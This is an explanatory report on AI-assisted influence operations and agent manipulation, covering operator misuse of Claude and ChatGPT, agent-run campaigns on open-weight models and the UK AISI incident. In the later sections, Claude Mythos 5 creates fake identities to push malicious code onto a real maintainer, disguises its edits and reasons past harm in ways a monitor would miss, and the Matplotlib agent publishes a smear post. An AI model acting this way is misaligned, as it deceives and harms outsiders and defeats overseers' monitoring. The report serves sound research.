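BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude for engineering at least as much as for writing. It sold access to a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia, and its own documents called the platform "military-grade". The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects. People fear for their own community's standing on these subjects, so a campaigner with the profiles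 would know which fear to raise in each district.

The company's staff had Claude build the targeting system and dashboards for about 1,000 fake X accounts. Claude also rewrote articles for a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, some of them from Russian and Chinese state media, with the original source removed. The operators also used Claude to work on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups, though it refused some of their requests. Anthropic found the account through its own detection systems.

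Users of the platform could choose how many artificial views to send to a target. One request was for a million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. Anthropic doesn't name the client who made the request, and the request isn't evidence that the prime minister was behind it. Anthropic also couldn't verify the platform's dashboards, which showed figures in the millions for one senior official. Even if those figures were accurate, they would partly count activity by the platform's own fake accounts. The company that sold the platform also produced the figures on how well it worked, so it may have misled its clients too.

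The most openly emotional instructions in Anthropic's report come from an operation in Bangladesh that used Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. One operator wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to follow. A program prompted Claude to write in fixed batches of 15 headlines and three detailed stories, all invented. They promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule. The operator wanted the audience to fear these invented events and expected them to be taken for real news, whereas the data-centre campaign used a worry that people could check against their own bills.

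### A think tank with borrowed scholars

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a campaign that relied on the apparent prestige of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. A group of people, very likely in Russia, promoted the institute by using ChatGPT to write posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, mostly in English. Some posts came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people but did little except share its articles. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were on X.

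The institute claimed on its website that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes with the wrong author. The site attributed one article on migration policy to an Australian professor of food chemistry. Most of the copied material was respectable, and the institute used it to make its own material look respectable too.

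That product was a "sovereignty index", which presented Russia favourably and came with reports on how Western countries were losing control of their own affairs. One report compared France to a safe whose contents were being sold off in parts. The index looked like a measurement, but the reports appealed to national pride and the fear of humiliation. ChatGPT wrote the posts that led people to the reports and articles, but not the reports or articles themselves. OpenAI found the rest of the campaign by investigating those posts.

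The operators had told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but an article about Germany on the website referred to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so someone had probably run a Slavic text through a translation program. OpenAI puts the campaign at the low end of Category Three, partly because its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not establish what they knew.

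### Who pays, and who gets caught

Most of these operators started with true stories by other people. The Chinese accounts linked to local news about PJM, LKM and Malaysia Pulse rewrote the work of working journalists, and the Burke Institute copied the work of academics. This takes less work than inventing stories, and a fact-checker who looks only at the content will often find little wrong with it.

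Many of the operations were also businesses. A contractor seems to have run "Data Center Bandwagon" for provincial governments, and LKM, BBS and the company Anthropic banned in 2025 all worked for paying clients. This protects the client, because an investigation that starts from the accounts usually ends at the contractor. It also makes ideology a poor guide to who is responsible. LKM supported different sides in different countries, and the politics of its 70 sites were incompatible, so an analyst could not have inferred its motives from its articles. According to Anthropic, the buyers include people who could not build such a system themselves or didn't want to.

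Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing misuse of their own products, and each sees only part of an operation. OpenAI and Anthropic can read an operator's instructions but, as Anthropic says of itself, cannot see the campaign once it goes live. X can see the accounts but not the prompts behind them. The data-centre campaign is unusually well understood because OpenAI, X and Linvill each published findings on a different part of it. DiResta, who worked on a research project that passed reports of election falsehoods to platforms, argues that political attacks on such work have made foreign influence harder to understand. Fewer outsiders can now check this evidence, so the public depends more on what the companies decide to release.

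OpenAI and X also have a stake in what they release. OpenAI needs data centres, and in its June report it called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that need them too. Linvill's search confirms that the accounts existed, so there is no reason to think either company made anything up. But X chose to describe 200 accounts that had criticised data centres and did not say what the other 199,800 had posted about.

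Careless operators are probably overrepresented as well. Fox8's operators published AI refusals, LKM's sites posted in unison and the Burke Institute left a Russian word in an English article. An unknown number of more competent operators might have avoided such mistakes. It is also hard to tell how the failed campaigns would have ended without interference, since Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience.

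Investigators know least about operators who never use a commercial American model. OpenAI could not determine why the people behind the data-centre campaign had used ChatGPT rather than a Chinese model. It had reported in February that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise locally run Chinese open-weight models. Operators who use these models leave no prompts for OpenAI or Anthropic to read, so investigators have to start from the accounts and posts.

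## Campaigns that agents ran from start to finish

On 18 September 2026, Frenkel and colleagues reported in the New York Times on four campaigns in which agents built on Chinese open-weight models wrote the posts and operated the accounts. Investigators concluded that one Iranian and one Chinese campaign had state backing, and they traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

US officials called this one of the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. Their claim is narrower than the headline's "First-of-Their-Kind", because it allows for earlier cases and for agents running on other models.

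Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that open models allow a new level of autonomy. Closed models can plan and carry out long tasks at least as well as open ones, so his point is about oversight.

### Iran's invented Americans

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in big cities. They spread popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, a reprint of the Times story. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers.

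Meta had probably described the same network a month earlier. In August it reported removing 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that it had traced to Iran. The accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers living in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They too tagged journalists and politicians and posted anti-Republican material, and they also posted about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The link between the two networks is an inference, but so many matching details are unlikely to be a coincidence.

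If they are the same, the nearly 80,000 followers were on Instagram, and that figure doesn't measure the campaign's audience on X. The network was also small. Two or three paid trolls could run 35 accounts by hand, so the agents may have saved some wages without reaching a scale that people couldn't. The network may have had more accounts on X and TikTok, which Meta's count would not include.

The personas also ran meme accounts about civic life, so many followers may have come for the jokes and paid no attention to the supposed student or designer behind them. The Instagram accounts averaged about 2,600 followers each (79,400 ÷ 31), which is respectable for a meme page but doesn't measure trust.

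According to Meta, the personas tagged journalists and politicians to invite them to collaborate on content. The Chinese operators behind "Data Center Bandwagon" had similarly tried to recruit a YouTuber.

Meta doesn't mention agents in its account of this network. It describes "operators" who produced and amplified content, some of it AI-generated. This doesn't contradict the Times, because a platform can see what an account does but may not be able to tell what software controls it. US intelligence may have seen the operators' own systems. But the most important claim about the campaign, that agents ran it, comes from people the Times did not name.

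DiResta writes that Iranian state propagandists also used Claude, a closed American model, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. A government could plausibly plan with a closed model and run the accounts with an open one, but there is no sign that the people who drafted the doctrine also ran these agents.

### IntelEye's 10,000 accounts

Former employees of NSO Group, a spyware maker that the United States has blacklisted, founded the Tel Aviv company IntelEye in 2023. A US security official told the Times that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The agents answered posts and comments about Israel's national election, due in October 2026, and published content for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

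In The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents* (2026), IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek says the company bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents running on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents used them to comment on posts and boost engagement, with little success.

If Sellek is right, IntelEye's agents did not handle every stage, because someone else had already opened the accounts. The official and Sellek could both be partly right if the agents opened some accounts and the company bought others. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), which summarises the Times story, describes agents doing "nearly the entire process", which fits IntelEye better.

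IntelEye has skilled engineers but still had trouble with accounts. By Sellek's numbers, nine in ten were unusable, so each working account cost the company ten times the purchase price. Accounts are apparently plentiful, though. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant ones that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably as stock for later use. Meta reported them in connection with fraud, and they have no known link to IntelEye.

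Sellek denies that IntelEye runs influence campaigns. He told the Times that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with insufficient safeguards, meant to improve detection. The posts for and against Netanyahu fit this explanation, since a client would normally want only one side promoted. They would also fit a company that was preparing a product demonstration or building an audience in each camp. Influence campaigns have taken both sides before, as when Russian trolls organised rival rallies in Houston in 2016.

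Testing agents on real platforms is reasonable, because a simulation such as the one at the University of Southern California leaves out account suspensions, and a defender would want to know which accounts a platform catches. But the obvious way to find out is to work with the platform's security team. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) reports that Sellek accepted that IntelEye should have informed the platforms. The experiment also didn't need to involve an election, since agents commenting on football would have tested the same defences without misleading voters.

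Uncertainty about whether IntelEye switched off the safeguards on DeepSeek's model further complicates his explanation. If it was among the operators who did, its work could show how the model behaves without safeguards, but not how weak they were to begin with.

Whatever the company intended, the comments misled Israeli readers about who was speaking and how many speakers there were. The Zurich researchers misled Reddit users in the same way, though they at least had approval from an ethics committee. Meta said it had detected and removed most of the accounts linked to IntelEye, and called the operation a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms.

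### The Chinese campaign and the second Israeli company

Officials gave few details of the Chinese campaign, but said it had state backing and had experimented with the same combination of agents and open-weight models. The word "experimented" suggests a trial, which would fit Ohlberg's finding that fully autonomous systems in the Chinese industry were still mostly being tested. This is not evidence that GoLaxy or any other company in her research was involved.

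Even less is clear about the second Israeli campaign, except that investigators traced it to a private company. Two other investigations in 2026 described Israeli influence-for-hire operations, but they may not have covered this campaign.

Meta's August report describes a commercial network whose automated accounts used AI to write comments in bulk. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The operators called their method "Mother-Child", presumably because many small accounts served a few large ones. The network attacked candidates before France's municipal elections in March 2026 and spread stories about the "Islamization" of the country. It also ran anti-immigrant campaigns in Britain and Australia, and used a small cluster of bots to target the New York mayoral race.

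About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts, although the operators had spent only around $100 on advertising. Even if the network's Instagram accounts all followed each other, they would make up less than half a percent of that total, so almost all the followers came from outside the network. The operators may have bought followers, and the figure doesn't show how many were real people.

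The other possible case is BlackCore, an Israeli company. The Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026) describes how BlackCore trained government employees in Angola in a programme that included launching a supervised influence operation. Reuters had reported in May on campaigns that BlackCore allegedly ran in France around the municipal elections.

Meta's network also targeted France and Angola, so it might have been BlackCore's. But in Angola it spread anti-government messages, which would be odd work for a company training the government's staff, unless the company had clients on both sides. Identifying either operation as the second campaign in the Times would be a guess. BlackCore's training programme also shows that governments still pay to have people taught this work.

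### How Meta's two findings fit together

Meta wrote that experiments with automating the creation and distribution of AI content were perhaps the most "technically significant" development it had seen in influence operations. It also wrote that agents were not yet in use "extensively at scale", but it was referring to a different kind of automation.

In the Israeli comment network, Meta's example of automated content, people decided what the accounts were for and which pages to boost, and the model only wrote the text. An operation can therefore publish thousands of automated comments without using an agent.

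The Times blurred this difference by shortening a quotation. It reported that AI was now part of systems that could produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but left out Meta's next words, "per unit of output". The full sentence means that each comment takes little human work, since a few hours of setup can yield a great many comments. The shortened version suggests that the whole campaign needs hardly any people. Meta was also more tentative than the Times, writing that its findings "suggest a transition" towards such systems. The Jerusalem Post repeated the shortened quotation.

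Timing explains some of the remaining difference. Meta's report mainly covers the first half of 2026, while the Times placed IntelEye's campaign in the summer. The Iranian network falls within Meta's period, but 35 accounts would not amount to extensive use even if agents controlled them all. Meta could also have missed agents, or seen them without recognising what they were.

Meta expects agents to become a bigger problem. It wrote that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still limit full automation, and that defenders have an advantage that probably won't last indefinitely. Its investigators found the networks in the report mainly through account behaviour and technical traces, which remain even when the posts are better written.

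Another change in Meta's report is the use of "full-stack synthetic personas", for which AI produces the photo, the biography, the articles and videos of the invented person talking to the camera. One Russian network created "Ani, 25", who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and promised Armenians in Germany honest opinions about their country. The network was trying to help a pro-Russian billionaire's party in Armenia's June 2026 parliamentary election. State-linked operators and companies for hire are both using AI video, so the technique is no longer limited to a few well-funded groups.

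More elaborate personas did not necessarily attract more followers. The International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that OpenAI also investigated, made videos featuring its fictional analysts and former officials. Its operators spent around $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram ads but gained only about 200 followers on each platform, or $16 or more per follower. The Iranian network, which posted memes and used AI for only some of its content, had about 400 times as many Instagram followers.

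### Which claims rest on unnamed officials

The US officials spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss sensitive matters publicly, which is a normal reason. They may well have seen evidence that companies and academics cannot see, but readers can't examine it. The Jerusalem Post and The Express Tribune retold the Times story, so their articles add very little independent confirmation.

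| Claim | Who made it | What else supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents handled every stage | Unnamed US officials | Sellek confirms that agents used IntelEye's accounts, but says the company bought them |
| Most operators had switched off the safeguards | Unnamed US officials | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, so this is plausible |
| The Iranian accounts posed as Americans, tagged public figures and had nearly 80,000 followers | Unnamed officials and researchers | Meta describes a network that matches closely |
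| The Iranian state backed that campaign | Unnamed people with knowledge of it | Meta found links to "actors in Iran", which is less specific |
| IntelEye's agents discussed the Israeli election on thousands of accounts | An unnamed US security official | Sellek confirms the project, but says about 1,000 accounts worked and disputes its purpose |
| China tried the same method | Unnamed officials | They gave too little detail for outsiders to check |

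The descriptions of the accounts are therefore fairly reliable for Iran, while the claim that agents were used there is credible but unconfirmed. The same claim is fairly reliable for IntelEye. The Chinese case is mostly a lead for other investigators to follow.

### The autumn elections and a later disclosure

IntelEye's agents were discussing Israel's October election before the vote. Their part in the online argument was probably small, because they had around 1,000 working accounts and the company admitted they had little success.

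The link to the US midterm elections in November is weaker. Some officials told the Times they worried that operators might use similar methods on American voters before the vote, but they did not present this as a finding. The Iranian accounts did comment on American politics in an election year, but if they were the accounts in Meta's report, Meta had removed them by August, more than two months before polling day.

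Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Times that agent-led campaigns would probably become more common, and that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". His prediction seems right, since the models are free and improving. Agents may come to blend in, but these cases offer little evidence that they can now, because Meta removed most of IntelEye's accounts and the Times called all the campaigns crude.

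Operators also reach audiences through news outlets. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian operation, disclosed by OpenAI in October, that used ChatGPT and invented journalists to plant propaganda in media outlets around the world. OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 out of 6, the first campaigns it had reported as having a high impact. On the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI has used for earlier cases, those ratings mean that mainstream media carried the material and, in the more serious case, that a celebrity or politician repeated it. An operator with an invented journalist can reach a newspaper's readers by convincing one editor, without needing a thousand accounts on X.

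## Agents that seek an audience without being told to deceive

In the campaigns described so far, people used AI to influence the public. An agent can also manipulate people to achieve some other goal, such as getting a piece of software accepted. What we can learn about the agent from such a case depends on how much of the manipulation its operator had asked for.

### Two accounts that admitted to being AI

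In April 2023, somebody gave an agent called ChaosGPT goals that included destroying humanity, dominating the world and controlling people through manipulation. ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model prompt itself. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and that its operator had assigned it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI".

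The agent first searched Google for weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb it had no way of getting. It then turned to Twitter. Dupré, in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, quotes its reasoning that manipulation, unlike destruction and dominance, did not require resources it lacked. It planned to analyse the comments on its earlier tweets, reply with a tweet that would encourage supporters, research manipulation techniques, and use social media to manipulate people's emotions.

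The agent made an emotional argument that humans are the most destructive and selfish creatures on Earth and must be eliminated to save the planet. Many people feel guilty about the environment, but few want humanity to end because of it. The account gained about 10,000 followers, most of whom probably followed it for entertainment, and most replies mocked it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* judged that the agent had neither the intelligence nor the means to do serious harm, but warned that one person giving a more capable agent the same order would be enough to cause it.

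ChaosGPT's operator wrote manipulation into both the agent's character and its goals, so the case shows that an operator can request manipulation in a prompt but very little about the model's own tendencies. People usually used Auto-GPT to develop business ideas, and with that goal the same model would presumably have looked for customers instead of researching bombs. The agent's notes also included a reminder to keep the manipulation legal, which doesn't suggest a fixed goal of ending the world.

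Truth Terminal, an X account that the New Zealander Andy Ayrey set up in 2024, was just as open about being AI and did much better. It ran on a model trained partly on Ayrey's conversations with other models, and it posted crude jokes, philosophy and requests for money. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October 2024 the account promoted a joke cryptocurrency that a stranger had created, and its total value rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. The account later passed 200,000 followers.

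Ayrey screened the posts, so Truth Terminal was less independent than its reputation suggests. He wanted a provocative character but didn't ask for a false identity, and anyone who looked could find out that the account was an AI and that he ran it. An AI account can therefore win a large audience on X, and move a lot of money, without posing as a person. However, jokes and the hope of getting rich may attract followers that a political argument wouldn't.

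### What happens when training rewards likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) told two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write social media posts "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". For each of 1,024 news articles, a model wrote two posts, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o mini, each chose the one they would like.

El and Zou used two training methods. The first trained the model to imitate the post that most readers had chosen, along with the reasoning that led to it. The second, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the readers had thought of both posts. The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new articles, measuring how often simulated readers preferred the trained model's post to the original model's, and had GPT-4o check the posts for disinformation.

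In their best-known result, Qwen trained with text feedback gained 7.5% in engagement and produced 188.6% more disinformation. The engagement gain means that its posts won 57.5% of contests, where 50% would be a tie. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

The other versions of the experiment had different results. El and Zou repeated it with two kinds of simulated reader, one with short biographies and one with only demographic details such as age, sex and income.

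| Readers | Model and training | Contests won against the original model | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen, imitation | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Biographies | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Biographies | Llama, imitation | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Biographies | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Demographics | Qwen, imitation | 52.4% | 2.70% | 2.38% |
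| Demographics | Qwen, text feedback | 55.7% | 2.70% | 4.79% |
| Demographics | Llama, imitation | 55.1% | 5.86% | 4.39% |
| Demographics | Llama, text feedback | 55.8% | 5.86% | 5.66% |

All eight trained models got more likes, but disinformation rose in three and fell in five. On this evidence, training for likes can increase disinformation but doesn't do so reliably.

The test for disinformation was also narrow, because it checked only whether a post contained a number that wasn't in the article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. That is an error, but a post describing an invented massacre without giving a number would have passed.

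The change in tone was more consistent. In a separate task, the models wrote short campaign speeches and were told to stay faithful to the candidate's biography. Populist language such as "take back" and "fight for the people" became more common in all eight cases. The models described one candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training, and as running against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterward. This fits evidence from real posts that attacks on the other side get shared more.

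The study's main weakness is its simulated readers. One of their biographies was that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The readers had to choose one of two posts, so they couldn't scroll past both, look up a fact or unfollow an account that kept getting things wrong. El and Zou accept that real users might penalize accounts for making things up. They tested one model on people, but only for sales. Participants chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is close to the result with simulated customers. This is decent evidence that training on simulated customers can produce text that real ones prefer, but it doesn't show that real people prefer made-up news.

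Nobody asked these models to mislead readers, and the result could have occurred without the models intending it, because the training kept whatever readers had picked. X's feed ranking rewards engagement, so an operator who kept retraining a model on its most successful posts might get the same drift toward misleading posts without asking for it.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it running on their own computer. According to Willison (2026), the project had labelled the job a "good first issue", meaning one suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which changes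 to accept, rejected the change because the project requires every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the code.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the agent responded. It searched through his past work and looked up personal information about him, then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy. The agent claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It used the language of oppression and justice to make readers angry on behalf of an excluded contributor, and it presented invented details as fact.

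The post was manipulative because it tried to shame a man into changing a decision by inventing motives for him, although it didn't hide that an AI had written the code or fake a crowd. The agent later apologised in the discussion thread and in another post.

It is less clear how much of this the operator wanted. Shambaugh thought that probably no human had ordered the attack, but he wrote that before the operator came forward and without knowing what was in the agent's personality file. A file that told it to be combative would amount to asking for some of this behaviour. 404 Media also warns that people overhype such agents, noting that Moltbook, a social network for them, contained a lot of human activity presented as impressive AI behaviour. The operator had probably asked for code contributions and some sort of personality, which is much less than ChaosGPT's operator asked for.

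The attack doesn't show that the agent was angry, because the internet is full of furious posts by people whose work was rejected, and a model trained on them can produce another, including phrases like "Let that sink in". It can produce the apology just as easily. Shambaugh worries about the consequences, for example that an employer's AI might one day find the post and report that he is a bigot. He thinks this attack was ineffective but that a similar one would work today against the right person. A few commenters on his blog did take the agent's side.

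### Fake supporters in a British government test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It didn't ask the model to persuade anyone. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which was normal for its tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

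In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unconnected with the test, where a maintainer had to approve it before it could be included. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer. The Record adds that the fake accounts posted endorsements, making the change appear to have community support. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also complained to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

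This was synthetic consensus on a small scale, with a few invented supporters and one person to convince. It resembles the Matplotlib case because both agents needed someone else's approval to complete their tasks. The Matplotlib agent had already made an honest argument and lost, whereas Mythos 5 had no honest argument to make because no maintainer would knowingly accept malicious code.

The institute says that it never told the model to deceive anyone, but its test made deception more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and it had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. The mistake doesn't fully explain the deception, because the model behaved similarly in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The agent manipulated people more in this case than in any of the others, even though its operator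 had asked for the least manipulation.

### What the institute and Anthropic concluded

Mythos 5's written reasoning referred to the maintainers as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), working for the institute, tested whether better information would have stopped the model from submitting the code. They replayed the run in a simulation, starting just before the submission. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real.

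After about four additions, the model more often than not answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it continued in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested this way also often continued in situations where they answered, when asked, that continuing would cause real harm.

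Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that favours whatever conclusion lets the task continue. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think the model's motive was probably to complete the task, but they can't confirm this, partly because their evidence comes from the model's own reasoning and answers.

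Such reasoning also makes oversight harder. Anthropic had a similar incident with Mythos 5, and the monitor it used to review the model's behaviour would probably have missed it because the model's stated reasons made its actions look acceptable.

Anthropic called the episode in the institute's test "a serious failure of alignment", according to Constantin. Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. Anthropic also found that its newer models began the same attack much less often in replays. The institute saw a similar drop in a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Six of the eight models tried it at least once.

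The institute won't yet credit the improvement to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models are also much better at recognising an alignment test. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently towards a real maintainer. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs. When it did hold back in these scenarios, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, rather than the harm it would do.

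## Whether the campaigns reach people and change opinions

A campaign on X is aimed at thousands of strangers, so no single decision reveals whether it worked, and outsiders mostly see posts and reaction counts. In the British test, the malicious code had to get past one maintainer, whose refusal showed at once that the pressure had failed.

Five quantities are easy to confuse. In the railway campaign, output would be the 10,000 replies that the agents publish. Reach would be the number of people who have at least one reply on their screen. Real engagement would be the likes and answers from people the contractor doesn't control. Changed opinion would be the number of people who turn against the railway because of the campaign, and changed behaviour would be the number who then sign a petition or vote differently. A campaign can do well on one of these and fail on the next. It can also change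 opinions without engagement, because a commuter can be persuaded by a reply without liking or answering it.

AI companies know most about output, and the best evidence on opinions and votes concerns a campaign that people ran years before ChatGPT existed.

### The Breakout ratings of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) rates most of the influence operations it describes on the Breakout Scale, and OpenAI used the same scale for its Chinese cases. The ratings are based on how far the material spread, so they give some indication of reach and engagement but don't measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

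| Category | Operation | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | "Tech and Tariffs", China (OpenAI) | Posts on X only, most with little or no visible engagement |
| One | Praise for a Kenyan minister | Posts stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| Two | LKM's 70 fake newsrooms | The network's own sites and X accounts, with no spread beyond them |
| Two | BBS's platform in Malaysia | Several platforms, no sign of reaching real communities |
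| Two | A network linked to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group | The group's own media and supporting accounts |
| Three | Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Several platforms, with channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards passing the content on |
| Three | Fake news for the Awami League in Bangladesh | Matching videos on channels across several platforms |
| Three | A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, directed from the United Arab Emirates | Activity on several platforms |
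| Four | A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts, which local news outlets also carried |

OpenAI gave "Data Center Bandwagon" no separate rating, but found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

The Category Three ratings for the Iranian and Bangladesh operations seem too high. Nimmo puts an operation that is merely present on several platforms in Category Two, and both cases seem closer to that definition. The Iranian material spread through sympathetic channels, and some of its operators paid to promote it on more than 100 of them. In Bangladesh, Anthropic found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The gap between the Chinese operation's Category One rating and the Iranian operation's Category Three rating therefore reflects the number of platforms and friendly channels more than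 the number of people who took notice.

The radio station in the Category Four case had a real audience, but AI didn't create it. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up and funded the station in 2017, and Claude helped produce scripts for it. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content. OpenAI's two higher-rated cases from October, which placed propaganda in news outlets under the names of invented journalists, also relied on an existing audience.

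A network with a low rating can also deeply affect a few people. The MEK-linked operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. That network is rated Category Two. But a message from a trusted friend may well matter more than a thousand posts from strangers, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* finds the scale inadequate for cases like this.

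### Why large numbers mislead

How large the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter appears depends on what one counts. Twitter reported 288 million views of the Russian accounts' posts over two and a half months and 1.4 million likes, reposts and other direct interactions, about a 200-fold difference. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 32 million American users had at least one such post in their timelines over eight months. All three figures could be right. Views count the same person many times, interactions leave out people who read without responding, and the timeline estimate includes users who never scrolled down to the posts.

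The number of posts a campaign produces can also be misleading. Nimmo notes that the Internet Research Agency posted over 9 million tweets between 2014 and 2017, but more of them were in Russian than in English, so the total exaggerates its effort to influence Americans.

Audience counts can also include fake activity that the operator created or bought. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes a pro-China operation on YouTube called Shadow Play, whose channels collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some of the videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. The operation's roughly 4,500 videos averaged about 27,000 views each, which would be a respectable audience if the viewers were real. But a view count doesn't show which views were bought, or whether real viewers were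 bored or convinced. Operators' dashboards, such as the one BBS built for Malaysia, have the same weakness.

Follower counts can overstate an audience, as they may have for the Iranian meme accounts, or understate it, because other people repost the content. By election day in 2016, reposts accounted for 75% to 80% of users' exposures to foreign influence accounts, mostly through ordinary accounts they followed.

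### Russian accounts and the 2016 election

Eady and colleagues measured potential reach, opinions and votes for the same 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed these users in three waves between April and October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected the 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by every account these users followed, and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as state-backed.

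One percent of the sample, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. The study's totals imply that the other 90% each had roughly ten Russian posts in their timelines over eight months. In the last month of the campaign, when the Russian accounts were busiest, the average timeline held about 4 of their posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents, but most strong Republicans would have voted for Donald Trump anyway.

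Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines had changed their views more. They found no meaningful relationship for positions on eight issues, for ideology, for how far apart the two candidates seemed, or for how people voted.

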